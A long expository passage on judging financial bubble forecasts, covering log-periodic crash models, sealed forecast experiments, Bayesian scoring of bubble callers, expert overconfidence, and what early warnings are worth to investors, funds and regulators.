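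In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* (1998), Laloux, Potters and colleagues criticised the method. Supporters had publicised a successful forecast of the sharp fall in share prices in October 1997. The critics disclosed that similar analysis had predicted a crash in Japanese government bonds for the end of May 1995. One of them, who helped run a fund management company, had bought $1 million of options that would pay out if the crash happened. It did not, and only careful trading saved the fund from a loss. They argued that one success in at least two attempts proves nothing, particularly when the forecaster has seven constants to adjust and the data are noisy.

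Anders Johansen, a co-author of Sornette's, replied to Laloux, Potters and colleagues. One point in dispute was whether a fall in a bond price was large enough to count as a crash and so validate the method afterwards. In *Reply to Johansen's comment*, Laloux's group answered that falls of that size were not exceptional. The two sides had no agreed size for a crash, so they could not agree on whether the forecast had failed.

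Sornette and Johansen (2001), in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, conceded that they had not set out a precise procedure for predicting crashes and that false alarms are hard to avoid. They objected to rejecting the model after one failure. Their objection is reasonable for a method that claims to give probabilities, but judging such a method requires a complete record of its failures. Feigenbaum (2001), in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, complained that nobody outside the group could test the method while the group kept the details secret.

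Later tests of the log-periodic power law formula gave mixed results. In *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, Brée and Joseph (2010) fitted the formula to the rises before 11 crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven of the fits had constants within the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had given as typical of a bubble. The predicted crash date also depended on which stretch of data they used. But they found that the formula could have predicted the index's large fall in the global downturn of 2008.

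A close fit is weak evidence that the pattern is real. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan, 2026) tested the formula on simulated data from communication networks. On data with the pattern built in, the formula predicted the time of collapse to within about six time steps from 400 steps away. But it also fitted smooth curves with no log-periodic swings almost perfectly, explaining more than 99% of their variation. It gave no reliable warning in 12 simulated collapses caused by overloaded equipment. Markets may behave differently from networks, but forecasters face the same danger of fitting a pattern that isn't there.

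### Two forecasts about housing

In March 2003, seven months after Baker's first warning, Wei-Xing Zhou and Sornette released *2000-2003 Real Estate Bubble in the UK but not in the USA*. They found "unmistakable signatures" of a bubble in British house prices and expected it to finish around the end of 2003, with either a crash or a change of direction. In the United States they found no bubble, because new-house prices had grown at a steady 2.3% a year after inflation. They were looking for accelerating prices, while Baker had compared prices with rents, so both findings can be true.

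Two years later, in *Is There a Real-Estate Bubble in the US?*, Zhou and Sornette assessed their own British forecast. They dated the turning point to mid-2004 and wrote that in 2003 they had identified two potential dates, the end of that year and mid-2004. The second date was correct, but it came from a version of the formula they had judged less suitable at the time, which gave dates between February and August 2004. The version they recommended gave dates between late November 2003 and late January 2004, and their published conclusion was the end of 2003. The fair score is therefore an error of about six months, which is still good for a forecast made fifteen months ahead.

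It is not entirely clear whether the British forecast predicted a slowdown or a crash. *Financial Bubbles, Real Estate bubbles, Derivative Bubbles* (2009) calls mid-2004 the peak of the British bubble, but Sumner's comparison of countries showed that British prices did not collapse. The forecast was nearly right about when growth would slow, but it misled anyone who took it as a warning of a crash.

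The American forecast in the 2005 paper was more successful. By then 21 states and the District of Columbia showed accelerating house prices, and Zhou and Sornette concluded that the turning point would "probably occur around mid-2006". Zhou and Sornette (2007) later reported in *Analysis of the real estate market in Las Vegas* that the ten-city Case-Shiller index peaked in June 2006 and the twenty-city index in July. The forecast, made about a year ahead, was off by at most a few weeks.

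There are some reasons for caution. They took the date from a daily series they call the S&P 500 Home Index, apparently an index of home-builders' shares, but checked it against house prices. The simplest version of the formula gave dates too unstable to use, and a more elaborate one gave a wide spread around mid-2006. Krugman, who made his call two months later, also got the date right without any formula. For Las Vegas, the 2007 paper dates the end of the bubble to mid-2004, when growth began to slow to a normal rate, so what counted as the "end" varied from place to place.

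Sornette's forecasts for American shares seem to have done much worse. LeCompte reports in *When Stock Market Models Crash*, an article on an investment website, that by 2004 and 2005 the S&P 500 stood 50 to 60% above the lows Sornette had predicted.

### The sealed forecasts

Sornette's group at ETH Zurich began an experiment in November 2009 that answered some of these complaints (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010, *The Financial Bubble Experiment*). The group wrote each forecast in a document, kept it secret, and published its digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the text. Six months later it released the documents so anyone could check them against the fingerprints. The group promised to reveal every forecast, including the failures. Secrecy also kept the forecasts from influencing the market.

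Each forecast gave two date ranges for the end of the bubble, one with a stated probability of 60% and a wider one with 90%. The first round covered four assets.

| Asset | 60% range | Outcome reported by the group |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 Oct to 29 Nov 2009 | Growth stopped within the range; an 11% fall began about a month after it |
| European corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009 to 16 Jan 2010 | Growth slowed from 20% to 9% a year, one to two months before the forecast |
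| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 to 25 Feb 2010 | A 13% fall began within the range |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 to 16 Mar 2010 | A 12% fall, then a steep recovery |

The group counted Brazilian shares and gold as successes. It conceded that the bond bubble had ended before the forecast and thought the cotton bubble was still growing.

These outcomes are hard to score because the group had not said in advance what would count as the end of a bubble. It admitted that "one would have liked in principle to state a precise definition of successes". The definition can change the score considerably under the interval score, a rule for ranges that Taggart and colleagues discuss. For a 60% range, this score is one fifth of the range's width plus the distance by which the event missed the range. The Brazilian forecast scores about 7 days if the bubble ended when growth stopped, but about 39 if it ended when the 11%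 fall began. The gold forecast scores about 22 days, even though the fall began inside the range, because the range was nearly four months wide.

The second round, in May 2010, named seven bubbles and gave ranges for four of them: palladium, platinum, the Nasdaq and American property shares (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, volume II, 2010). In the third round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (*The Financial Bubble Experiment*, volume III, 2010) named 27 bubbles and gave ranges for 25. They later marked each forecast −1, 0 or 1 on a scale they call "somewhat subjective". At least 15 of the 25 ranges got the top mark, and three got the lowest.

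Those 15 successes are worth much less than 15 separate ones. At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November 2010, the last day of data the forecasts used. Most of the forecasts were therefore about a single fall that affected shares, metals, crops and a currency together. The Jakarta share index and the shares of F5 Networks, Starbucks and United Rentals had no such correction, and of those four forecasts only the one for F5 got the top mark. The London forecast also got the top mark, although the correction came two weeks before its 60% range began and only its 90% range included the date.

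The group set out to show that it could date the end of bubbles better than chance, but in 2009 it wrote that chance "remains to be quantified". Falls of 11 to 13% are common in volatile assets, and cotton had already fallen by similar amounts several times in the previous year. The published date ranges are precise enough for a proper score and for a comparison with a forecast based on ordinary risk. But the group would also have had to seal a definition of the event, such as a 20% fall from the peak, along with the dates.

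## How to tell foresight from constant warning

Few people who call bubbles make enough dated forecasts to be scored properly, so listeners usually judge them on one or two famous successes. But someone who warns all the time will be right whenever a crash comes. A success is therefore stronger evidence of skill when the same warning would rarely have come true without it.

### What one correct call shows

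Suppose that 10% of the people who call bubbles have skill. A crash follows within two years of 80% of their calls. It also follows 53% of everyone else's, which is the crash rate after an industry's shares have doubled. Out of 1,000 callers, 100 are skilled, and 80 of those will be right. Of the other 900, 477 will be right. The chance that a successful caller has skill is therefore

80 / (80 + 477) ≈ 14%

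One success raises the probability that a caller is skilled only from 10% to 14%. Even if skilled callers were never wrong, it would rise only to 17%. A failure is more informative. It lowers the probability to about 5%, because 20 skilled callers fail, compared with 423 of the others. Two successes and one failure leave the probability at roughly 10%. A caller would need six independent successes in a row before skill became more likely than luck.

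The deadline also matters. The table assumes that 6.5% of outstanding skilled calls and 3.1% of other outstanding calls come true each month, which gives the same 80% and 53% after two years.

| Deadline | Skilled calls right | Other calls right | Chance of skill after a success | Chance of skill after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 17% | 18% | 8% |
| 1 year | 55% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
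| 2 years | 80% | 53% | 14% | 5% |
| 5 years | 98% | 85% | 11% | 1% |
| 10 years | nearly 100% | 98% | 10% | 0.2% |

With no deadline, callers with foresight and callers who warn constantly would both be right nearly 100% of the time, so a success shows almost nothing. Failure by a distant deadline is strong evidence against a caller's foresight, but a caller who sets no deadline never has to record a failure.

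The date of the crash is better evidence of skill than the fact that it happened. In this example, a crash in the first month after a call is about twice as likely if the caller is skilled. This difference shrinks each month and is gone after about 21 months. From then on, a crash counts against the caller, because a skilled call would probably have come true sooner. If the crash comes in month 40, the chance that the caller is skilled is about 5%, half what it was before the call.

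That result holds only if skill means recognising booms that will end soon. Someone may be good at judging value but have no sense of timing, in which case a late crash is much weaker evidence against them. The way to test skill at judging value is to compare long-run returns, as Campbell and Shiller did.

### How experts excuse a miss

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting predictions from experts on politics and economics. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the resulting book, describes the method. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes by how likely each seemed. Tetlock then measured their calibration (whether events they had given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time) and their discrimination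 (whether they gave high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that did not).

The experts barely beat a rule that gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, and they lost to simple formulas that extended the recent past into the future. Neither experience nor forecasting in their own field made a difference, but their style of thinking did. Using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels, Tetlock found that "foxes", who piece together many smaller and sometimes conflicting ideas, did better on both measures than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

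Tetlock also recorded what the experts said when their forecasts failed. Many called the result a near miss. Others said they had made the right mistake, since it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock tried adjusting the scores to allow for this, but the hedgehogs still trailed. Some hedgehogs gave a defence close to the off-on-timing one. They complained that the questions covered too short a period, and said the long-run direction of events was clear even if single events were hard to predict.

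Collins points out that this complaint is weak because the hedgehogs came from opposing ideological camps, so only a few of them could have been right about the long run. But if one forecaster predicts new highs in share prices and another predicts a crash, and neither gives a date, both will normally turn out to be right.

According to Collins, almost none of the experts argued that other people's failed predictions should get the same allowance for near misses as their own. *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) reports two studies of how experts react to the suggestion that history nearly took another course. They rejected the suggestion in the first study, when it undermined their preferred explanation of the past, but embraced it in the second, when it protected a failed forecast. Both tendencies were strongest in experts who liked simple explanations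 and firm conclusions.

The first study was about explanations of history, so it is only indirect evidence of how experts treat their own correct forecasts. It does suggest that they seldom attribute a success to luck. Many of them also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had. When they set their odds, few considered how likely the event would be if their own view of the world was wrong. In the bubble-caller example, that probability is the 53%, and a forecaster who ignores it will take any crash as proof of skill.

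The off-on-timing defence is still sometimes legitimate. A forecaster who said beforehand that the date was uncertain, and gave a wide range, deserves some patience. It is also reasonable to keep a well-supported theory after one failure. Tetlock's paper ends with the observation that one person may see a willingness to entertain near misses as open-mindedness and another may see it as evasion.

The defence is much weaker if the forecaster thinks of it only after the date has passed. It also has to apply to successes. If the timing of a crash is mostly chance, a forecaster who published a warning a month before the peak was mostly lucky with the date, and should say so. The forecaster should also be able to name a new date by which the prediction will have failed, because otherwise they can respond to every year of rising prices by saying the crash hasn't come yet.

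### Why reckless forecasters get the famous hits

In the example so far, a success always raises the chance that the forecaster is skilled. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can lower that chance. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that this is because people who overreact to the signals they receive are more likely to predict extremes. Denrell and Fang derived the result from a formal model and supported it with two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts published in The Wall Street Journal.

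For example, suppose an outcome counts as extreme if it is more than two standard deviations above average, which happens about 2.3% of the time. Two forecasters each receive an estimate of the coming outcome, with errors that vary as much as the outcomes themselves. Half of the variation in the estimates is therefore error, so the best forecast is half as far from the average as the estimate. The careful forecaster makes that correction, while the reckless one reports the estimate unchanged.

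| | Careful | Reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts an extreme outcome | once in 430 forecasts | once in 13 forecasts |
| Share of those predictions that come true | 61% | 18% |
| Correct extreme predictions per 10,000 forecasts | 14 | 145 |
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The reckless forecaster is much less accurate by every measure but makes ten times as many correct extreme predictions. If the two types are equally common, reckless forecasters make ten out of every eleven correct extreme predictions. A journalist looking for someone who foresaw a shock will therefore probably find a reckless forecaster. To tell the two types apart, the journalist would have to check all of a forecaster's extreme predictions, since more than half of the careful forecaster's are right, compared with less than a fifth of the reckless one's.

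*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) summarises evidence from experts' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the Wall Street Journal. The most accurate forecasters overall were those who stayed closest to conventional wisdom. Other people saw the contrarians who had been right once or twice as the real sages, although those contrarians were wrong more often than right.

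A trader writing on the blog Daily Speculations objected that the data covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005, and asked why the study had not used a longer or more recent period. The complaint is fair, because the United States had no recession in those three years, and forecasts near the consensus have an advantage in calm times that they may lose in a crisis. The data also covered forecasts of interest rates and inflation rather than share prices. But the model doesn't depend on those three years, because it requires only that some forecasters overreact and that people notice hits more than misses.

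This argument is weaker for bubble calls, because crashes are not rare after prices have doubled. It is strongest against someone who predicts a crash in a market with no unusual run-up, where the base rate is low and predicting one requires an extreme reading of the evidence.

### The Economist's warnings since 1843

Financial journalists as a group also warn constantly. In November 2026 Marco Grotteria of London Business School, with Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of the University of Cambridge, released a study of bubble warnings in The Economist. They used large language models to analyse about 796,000 articles. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, reports that about 468,000 of them discussed financial markets substantively. The researchers had each of these scored on several features of speculative bubbles, including certain financial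 indicators and the intensity of speculative stories, then fed the scores into three statistical models that weight them differently.

The articles run from 1843 to 2013, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026). The researchers compared the resulting index with 22 bubbles in ten countries, including the railway mania of the 1840s, the internet boom and the housing boom before 2008.

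The magazine warned far too much. On average, its articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, according to a Financial Times column that Roush reprints in part in *Business journalists and bubbles* (2026). That was around four times the historical frequency of 5.7% given by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN in *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026). The implied chance never fell below 12%, and bubble warnings appeared in every month of the 170 years. A forecaster who always said 20% would have an average Brier score 38% worse than one who always said 5.7%, so a reader who knew the historical frequency would have done better to ignore the average warning.

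Changes in the warnings were more useful than their average level. Techkoll reports that when a month from a bubble was compared with a normal month, the index was higher in the bubble month 74% of the time, and 94% of the time for the internet bubble. Chance would give 50%. Powell argued that widespread bubble talk is reassuring, but did not make this comparison with normal times.

At 74%, readings from bubbles and normal times still overlap considerably. If both sets of readings follow bell curves of the same width, the average reading in a bubble month is only about 0.9 standard deviations above the average in a normal month. If one month in ten belongs to a bubble, a reading two standard deviations above the normal average would raise the probability of a bubble from 10% to about 31%, which deserves attention but is far from proof.

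A magazine that always warns can still give a useful signal, because readers who know about a constant exaggeration can subtract it. What remains is the variation. In a statement quoted by Wilkins, Grotteria says the question is whether journalists "are warning louder than usual." Averaging probably helps too. Tetlock found that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors partly cancelled out. An index built from thousands of articles may benefit in the same way.

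High readings of the index tended to precede lower returns on the Nasdaq over the next 12 to 24 months, and CFi.CN reports that using the index reduced the error in forecasts of 12-month Nasdaq returns by 11%. The Nasdaq Composite dates only from 1971, so one episode, the crash of 2000 to 2002, may account for much of that result.

Unless researchers prevent it, hindsight could also affect how a language model scores an article from 1999, because modern training text includes accounts of the crash of 2000. Bybee (2023) used language models to extract 120 years of economic expectations from historical news, and found that industries more exposed to a measure of excessive sentiment were more likely to crash after a run-up. That supports Grotteria's result, but hindsight could have affected both studies.

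One model in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026) gives a 97% probability of a bubble in AI stocks in September 2026. The probability is about 40% in the study's two other models, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026). None of these figures is the probability of an imminent crash, and the researchers say that identifying a bubble is different from predicting when it will burst.

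### What should raise credit

The economist Dirk Bezemer tried to establish in 2009 who had really foreseen the financial crisis. In a paper called *"No One Saw This Coming"*, he set four conditions:

- The forecaster explained how they had reached the conclusion.
- They went beyond a fall in property prices and explained how it would lead to a recession.
- They made the prediction themselves, in public.
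- They attached some timing to it.

Twelve people qualified, including Dean Baker and Robert Shiller. These conditions guard well against hindsight and exclude people who were merely pessimistic. But Bezemer started from a crisis that had happened and did not count people who met all four conditions for a crisis that never came, so his list can't show how reliable such forecasts are.

The explanation matters because a forecaster can be right for the wrong reason. Baker had predicted the mortgage defaults and financial strain that were central to the crisis. Peter Schiff, a stockbroker also on Bezemer's list, expected a housing collapse and a recession. But in his book *Crash Proof* (2007) he also expected the dollar to collapse, and he recommended foreign shares. In 2008 the dollar rose against most major currencies, and foreign shares fell even further than American ones. Schiff deserves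 credit for his housing forecast, but the larger disaster he described differed from the one that occurred.

To see how much the cause should count, suppose in the earlier example that skilled callers who are right about a crash also name the right cause 60% of the time, compared with 20% for other callers. Getting both right then raises the chance that a caller is skilled from 10% to about 33%, rather than to the 14% we get by ignoring the cause. If the caller is right about the crash but wrong about the cause, the chance falls to about 8%. On these assumptions, a caller who names the wrong cause should lose credit, even though newspapers will report that the prediction came true.

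A forecaster can reasonably be expected to name the weakness that would turn a fall into a crash, such as bad loans. It would be unfair to ask for the trigger as well, since almost any surprise can end a bubble in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. One of Sumner's readers on Econlib gives the example of Michael Burry, an investor who examined the individual holdings behind mortgage securities and concluded that they would eventually fail. Burry acted too early, but others could check his reasoning without waiting for prices to fall.

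Bezemer's requirement of "some timing" is too loose, because almost anything could meet it. A range of dates deserves credit if events could prove it wrong, as they could have with Krugman's outer limit of about three years.

A low number of false alarms should count for at least as much as any of these conditions. Suppose that skilled callers warn in only one boom out of four while everyone else warns in every boom. If 10% of forecasters are skilled, then about 3% of those warning at any given time are skilled, as are 4% of those whose warning is followed by a crash. If we look for skill among people who warned before a crash, we are therefore choosing from a group whose members are less likely to be skilled than a forecaster chosen at random.

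Counting false alarms is not enough if some are far more costly than others. In 2023 Sumner described on Econlib an imaginary forecaster who calls 100 assets bubbles and is right about 99 of them, which all fall to zero. The exception is Bitcoin, which the economist Tyler Cowen had called a bubble when it cost $30. Someone who had ignored the warnings and put $30 into each asset would have turned $3,000 into nearly $30,000 in ten years. A reader, Rajat, objected that the example works only if all 100 assets had a chance of such gains. Sumner agreed that 99 correct calls on companies like Ford or Boeing would impress him.

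Sumner also asks whether people lose enough credibility for false alarms they raised before 2008, or for poor forecasts since. John Paulson, a fund manager, made a fortune betting against mortgages but had weak results afterward, which Sumner takes as a sign that the success was luck. Several bad bets after one good one do suggest luck, although managing a large fund for years takes different skills from spotting one mispriced market.

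The last piece of evidence is how forecasters respond when their date passes. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that a boom is the dangerous kind, with a 3% chance of crashing each month, rather than an ordinary one, with a chance of about 0.6%. If no crash comes, that confidence should fall to 69% after two years and 48% after five. Continuing to warn after two years is reasonable, but after five the forecaster should consider the two kinds about equally likely, unless there is new evidence.

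Tetlock's experts generally changed their confidence less than they should have. Foxes made about 59% of the change that the arithmetic required and hedgehogs 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs changed their confidence in the wrong direction. In this example, a typical fox would still be 61% confident after five years, and a typical hedgehog 74%.

New evidence can also justify a stronger warning. When Marks and Shiller warned again in 2000, prices were much higher relative to past earnings than in 1996, so their greater alarm was a response to the market and not necessarily stubbornness. Owen Lamont, an economist at the fund manager Acadian, answered "not yet" when asked about an AI bubble in January 2026. By November, he put the chance of one at 70% and said a lot had changed that year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*). One change of mind doesn't prove skill,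 but a warning from someone who recently declined to give one is more informative than one from someone who warns constantly.

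## What an early warning is worth to those who hear it

A warning of a crash in technology shares is useless to someone who owns none, and not much use to a 30-year-old who won't touch her pension for decades. It could matter a lot to someone who retires next year. These listeners differ in how much a crash would cost them and in what they would have to give up to avoid the loss.

### The rule for acting on a warning

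Suppose an investor can insure her shares against a crash for one year. The insurance costs C whether or not a crash comes, and saves her a loss of L if one does. If the probability of a crash is p, the insurance saves her pL on average, so it is worth buying if

p > C / L

If insurance against a crash costs 5% of the value of an investor's shares and a crash would cut that value by 40%, she should buy it when the chance of a crash is above 12.5%.

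At the hazard rates used earlier, an ordinary American industry has about a 7% chance of crashing within a year, and a dangerous boom has a 31% chance. A convincing warning therefore raises investors' estimate of the chance of a crash from 7% to 31%. The table shows what the warning is worth to investors who pay different prices for protection against a 40% loss. The last column is the average yearly gain from hearing the warning, as a share of the value of the shares, if the warning is right.

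| Yearly cost of protection | Worth buying above | Without the warning | With the warning | Value of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | Buys | Buys | 0 |
| 5% | 12.5% | Does not buy | Buys | 7.4% |
| 10% | 25% | Does not buy | Buys | 2.4% |
| 15% | 37.5% | Does not buy | Does not buy | 0 |

The warning has value only for people whose protection costs between 2.8% and 12.4% a year. If it costs less, they would have bought it anyway, and if it costs more, they are better off taking the risk. If the warning is mistaken and the true chance is still 7%, the investor in the second row pays 5% for protection worth 2.8%, so listening costs her 2.2% a year.

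The size of the loss matters as much as the price of protection. If the 30-year-old worker expects share prices to recover long before she retires, a 40% crash may cost her only 4% in the end. Insurance at 5% would then cost more than the loss.

Selling shares differs slightly from insuring them, because selling costs the investor money only if prices keep rising. If G is the growth she would miss and L is the fall she would avoid, selling is the better choice when p, the chance of a fall, is above G/(G + L). With 15 points of missed growth and a 40% fall, the threshold is 27%, so a 31% chance is just enough to justify selling. If the boom speeds up and she would miss 25 points, the threshold rises to 38% and she should keep her shares. The traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model hold overpriced shares for much the same reason.

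### How the cost of waiting adds up

Protection that costs 5% a year and saves 40% in a crash pays for itself only if the crash comes within eight years. If the chance of a crash is 31% a year, a boom has about a 5% chance of lasting longer than that. If the chance is only 7% a year, the boom has a 56% chance of lasting that long, so a listener who believed a mistaken warning would more likely than not spend more on protection than it could save her.

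Her decision to renew should depend only on next year's chance, not on the premiums already paid. But many people can't keep paying. Even in a dangerous boom, someone who has to stop after three years has about a one-in-three chance of spending 15% and getting nothing.

The cost of selling early compounds, so in a fast boom a warning must come closer to the crash for sellers to break even. If shares rise by 20% a year and cash pays 5%, a seller comes out ahead after one year only if prices then fall by more than 12.5%. The fall has to exceed 33% after three years and 49% after five.

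Short sellers take the greatest risk. They borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. If the price doubles, they have lost as much as they sold the shares for, and the shares they owe are now worth twice as much.

### Three traders who were early

George Soros's Quantum Fund took this risk early in 1999. The Irrelevant Investor, a finance blog, reports that Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the fund, sold $200 million of technology shares short and had to buy them back a few months later at a loss of $600 million. *How to invest like the best*, from interactive investor, puts the loss at $700 million. A $600 million loss on a $200 million short means the shares quadrupled, unless the fund added to its position. Technology shares were already expensive, but the Nasdaq did not peak until March 2000.

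Druckenmiller then switched from betting against technology shares to buying them. In the third quarter of 1999 Soros's firm raised the share of its American stock portfolio in highly priced technology companies from less than 20% to about 60%, according to *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004). The Quantum Fund finished the year up 35%, according to CNNMoney (2000), but it held the shares too long. By the end of April 2000 it had lost 22% since the start of the year, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Volatile Market Forces Soros to Scale Back Risk in Quantum Fund*. That left the fund about 5% up over sixteen months. Although Druckenmiller had recognised the bubble, he lost money betting against it and lost money again after buying into it.

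Julian Robertson, whose firm Tiger Management had returned about 26% a year since 1980, refused to buy internet shares. His fund lost 22.5% in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tale of 2 Investors Reflects Split in Market*. Tiger and Soros's firm had been about the same size in mid-1998, but by the end of 1999 Tiger managed $8 billion and Soros's firm $17.3 billion. In October Robertson began requiring six months' notice for withdrawals instead of three. Clients still withdrew about a quarter of his Jaguar fund's assets in the last three months of the year. In March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked, he announced that he was closing the firm.

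Robertson's early bubble call was only partly to blame for his ruin, though people often cite it as the cause. Most of his losses seem to have come from cheap shares that became cheaper, and Brunnermeier and Nagel estimate that Jaguar had only a small bet against technology shares. His largest holding was the airline US Airways, which fell 37% in 1999, and his view of technology, though right, could not have helped him decide whether to own an airline.

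Michael Burry's bet against American mortgages limited what he could lose. From 2005 his fund bought credit default swaps, contracts under which the buyer pays a yearly premium and the seller pays out if a bond defaults. If the premium is 2% of the insured amount and a crash would make the bond worthless, the bet is worth making when the yearly chance of a crash is above 2%. At that rate, fifty years of premiums would equal the payout. A buyer who is two years early pays 4% of the insured amount, whereas Druckenmiller lost three times his stake within months.

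Burry's investors lost patience before his swaps paid off in 2007. The fund had to pay premiums on the swaps and report them at their current market price, and Landoni and Wang note in *Is the stock market really in an "AI bubble"?* that he suffered deep losses on paper before the collapse. Michael Lewis's *The Big Short* (2010) describes how investors demanded their money back and were infuriated when Burry refused to release the part tied up in the swaps. If his contract had let them withdraw it, the same correct forecast might have earned them very little.

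### Why clients leave at the worst time

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why this keeps happening to people who manage other people's money. Arbitrage means buying an asset where it is cheap and selling the same asset, or a very similar one, where it is expensive. The paper gives an example in which even the simplest arbitrage requires capital and carries risk, although textbooks describe it as involving neither.

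Two identical contracts for German government bonds trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt, and will make 5,000 marks when the prices meet. The exchanges require a deposit of 6,500 marks. If the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, she has to hand over another 5,000 marks at once. If she has the money, she still makes the profit in the end, but otherwise she has to close the trade at a loss, even though she was right about the mispricing.

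Professional traders mostly use clients' money, and the clients cannot judge the trade. They see only that the fund has lost money, which could be due to bad luck or to a bad manager, so it is reasonable for them to withdraw some of it. Shleifer and Vishny describe their reaction with a number, a. If a fund has put all of its $100 million into an underpriced asset and the price falls another 20%, the fund is left with

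100 − 20a

million dollars. If a is 1, clients withdraw nothing and the fund has $80 million. If a is 2, it has $60 million, and if a is 5 it has nothing. The asset is now a better bargain than before, but the fund has less money to buy it with, or has to sell.

The same thing happens in reverse to a fund that bets against overpriced shares. Its clients leave as the shares become more overpriced, which is when the bet becomes more attractive. Managers who foresee this will bet less from the start, which leaves prices further from fundamental value. Tony Dye's firm lost clients in the same way, though it held cash rather than short positions.

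In the model, clients learn only from past returns. In practice, managers can also explain the trade beforehand and say how much it might lose before it makes money. They can require notice for withdrawals too, as Robertson and Burry did, though Robertson's six months was not long enough.

### The funds that rode the boom

Early bubble calls were also useful to investors who did not intend to act on them straight away. Brunnermeier and Nagel examined the American shareholdings that 53 hedge fund managers reported each quarter from 1998 to 2000. They defined technology shares as those of the 20% of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. In March 2000, these shares made up 31% of the hedge funds' shareholdings, compared with 21% of the whole market. The funds should have owned few of them if well-informed investors corrected prices.

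The reports did not include short positions, so they would not have shown any bets the funds made against technology shares. The two economists therefore checked whether the funds' returns rose and fell with technology shares, and found that they did. Even specialist short sellers, who managed about 0.3% of hedge fund assets, did not target technology in particular until after July 1999.

Brunnermeier and Nagel think the hedge fund managers knew there was a bubble, because they sold individual technology shares before prices fell. The funds owned 0.54% of a typical technology company's shares one quarter before the price peaked, and 0.40% by the end of the peak quarter. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5% in the following quarter, but their other holdings had no such advantage. With only twelve quarters of data, luck could explain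 some of this. The managers also held plenty of technology shares when the whole sector peaked, so they were better at choosing among overpriced companies than at predicting when the boom would end.

A fund with that skill can use an overvaluation claim as a reminder to be ready to sell, but selling immediately would have been expensive. Hedge funds raised technology from 16% to 29% of their shareholdings in the third quarter of 1999, just before the sector almost doubled in five months. Ordinary listeners could not copy them, because the funds' reports became public at least 45 days after the end of each quarter. Without the funds' skill, these listeners could either sell too early or wait and probably sell too late.

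### What Dean Baker did with his own money

Households have one advantage over fund managers because they have no clients who can leave. Dean Baker acted on his own warnings twice. He reduced his shareholdings a couple of years before stocks peaked in March 2000, and he and his wife sold their Washington condominium in 2004, about two years before prices there peaked, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *These prophets of economic doom are worried about another collapse*.

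Both decisions look reasonable in hindsight. If Baker sold shares at the end of March 1998, when the S&P 500 was at about 1,100, he missed a further 39% rise. From September 2001 he could have bought them back for less than he sold them for, and at the October 2002 low they were 29% cheaper. Few people would have waited three and a half years without doubting themselves, but nobody could fire him for waiting.

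Baker timed the sale of his home better than his forecast. He published his first warning in August 2002 but sold two years later, after much of the rise in prices. On the national index, prices at the 2012 low were about 22% below their level in the third quarter of 2004, but only 2% below their level in August 2002. Prices in Washington followed a somewhat different path, but an owner who sold there on the day of the 2002 paper would probably have gained little.

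Some households also give up much more than others by acting on a warning. In the years before the peak, rents had risen much less than prices, so an owner could often sell and rent a similar home without paying more each month. The main cost was the sale. If fees take 6% of the price and selling would avoid a 22% fall, selling makes sense when the chance of that fall is above 27%. The chance would have to be much higher to justify selling for a family that would need to change schools and jobs. A family that can afford its mortgage and plans to stay for twenty years may lose nothing from the fall. Somebody who has not bought yet pays no fees by waiting, and can reasonably act on a much weaker warning.

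### How much notice regulators need

Regulators can use a warning that comes too early for most traders. In *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012), two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, say a usable indicator should signal a banking crisis at least a year and a half to two years ahead. Regulators need that time because statistics arrive late, officials watch a trend for some time before acting on it, and international rules give banks a year to meet a higher capital requirement, the cushion they must hold against losses. Coudert and Idier (2017) likewise ask for one to three years' notice, and warn that raising the requirement just before a crisis would make the banks' position worse.

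A signal can also be too early. Drehmann and Juselius set the limit at five years, because booms are popular and people will turn against restrictions that seem to have no purpose. The signal should be steady, since officials cannot tighten the rules one quarter and loosen them the next.

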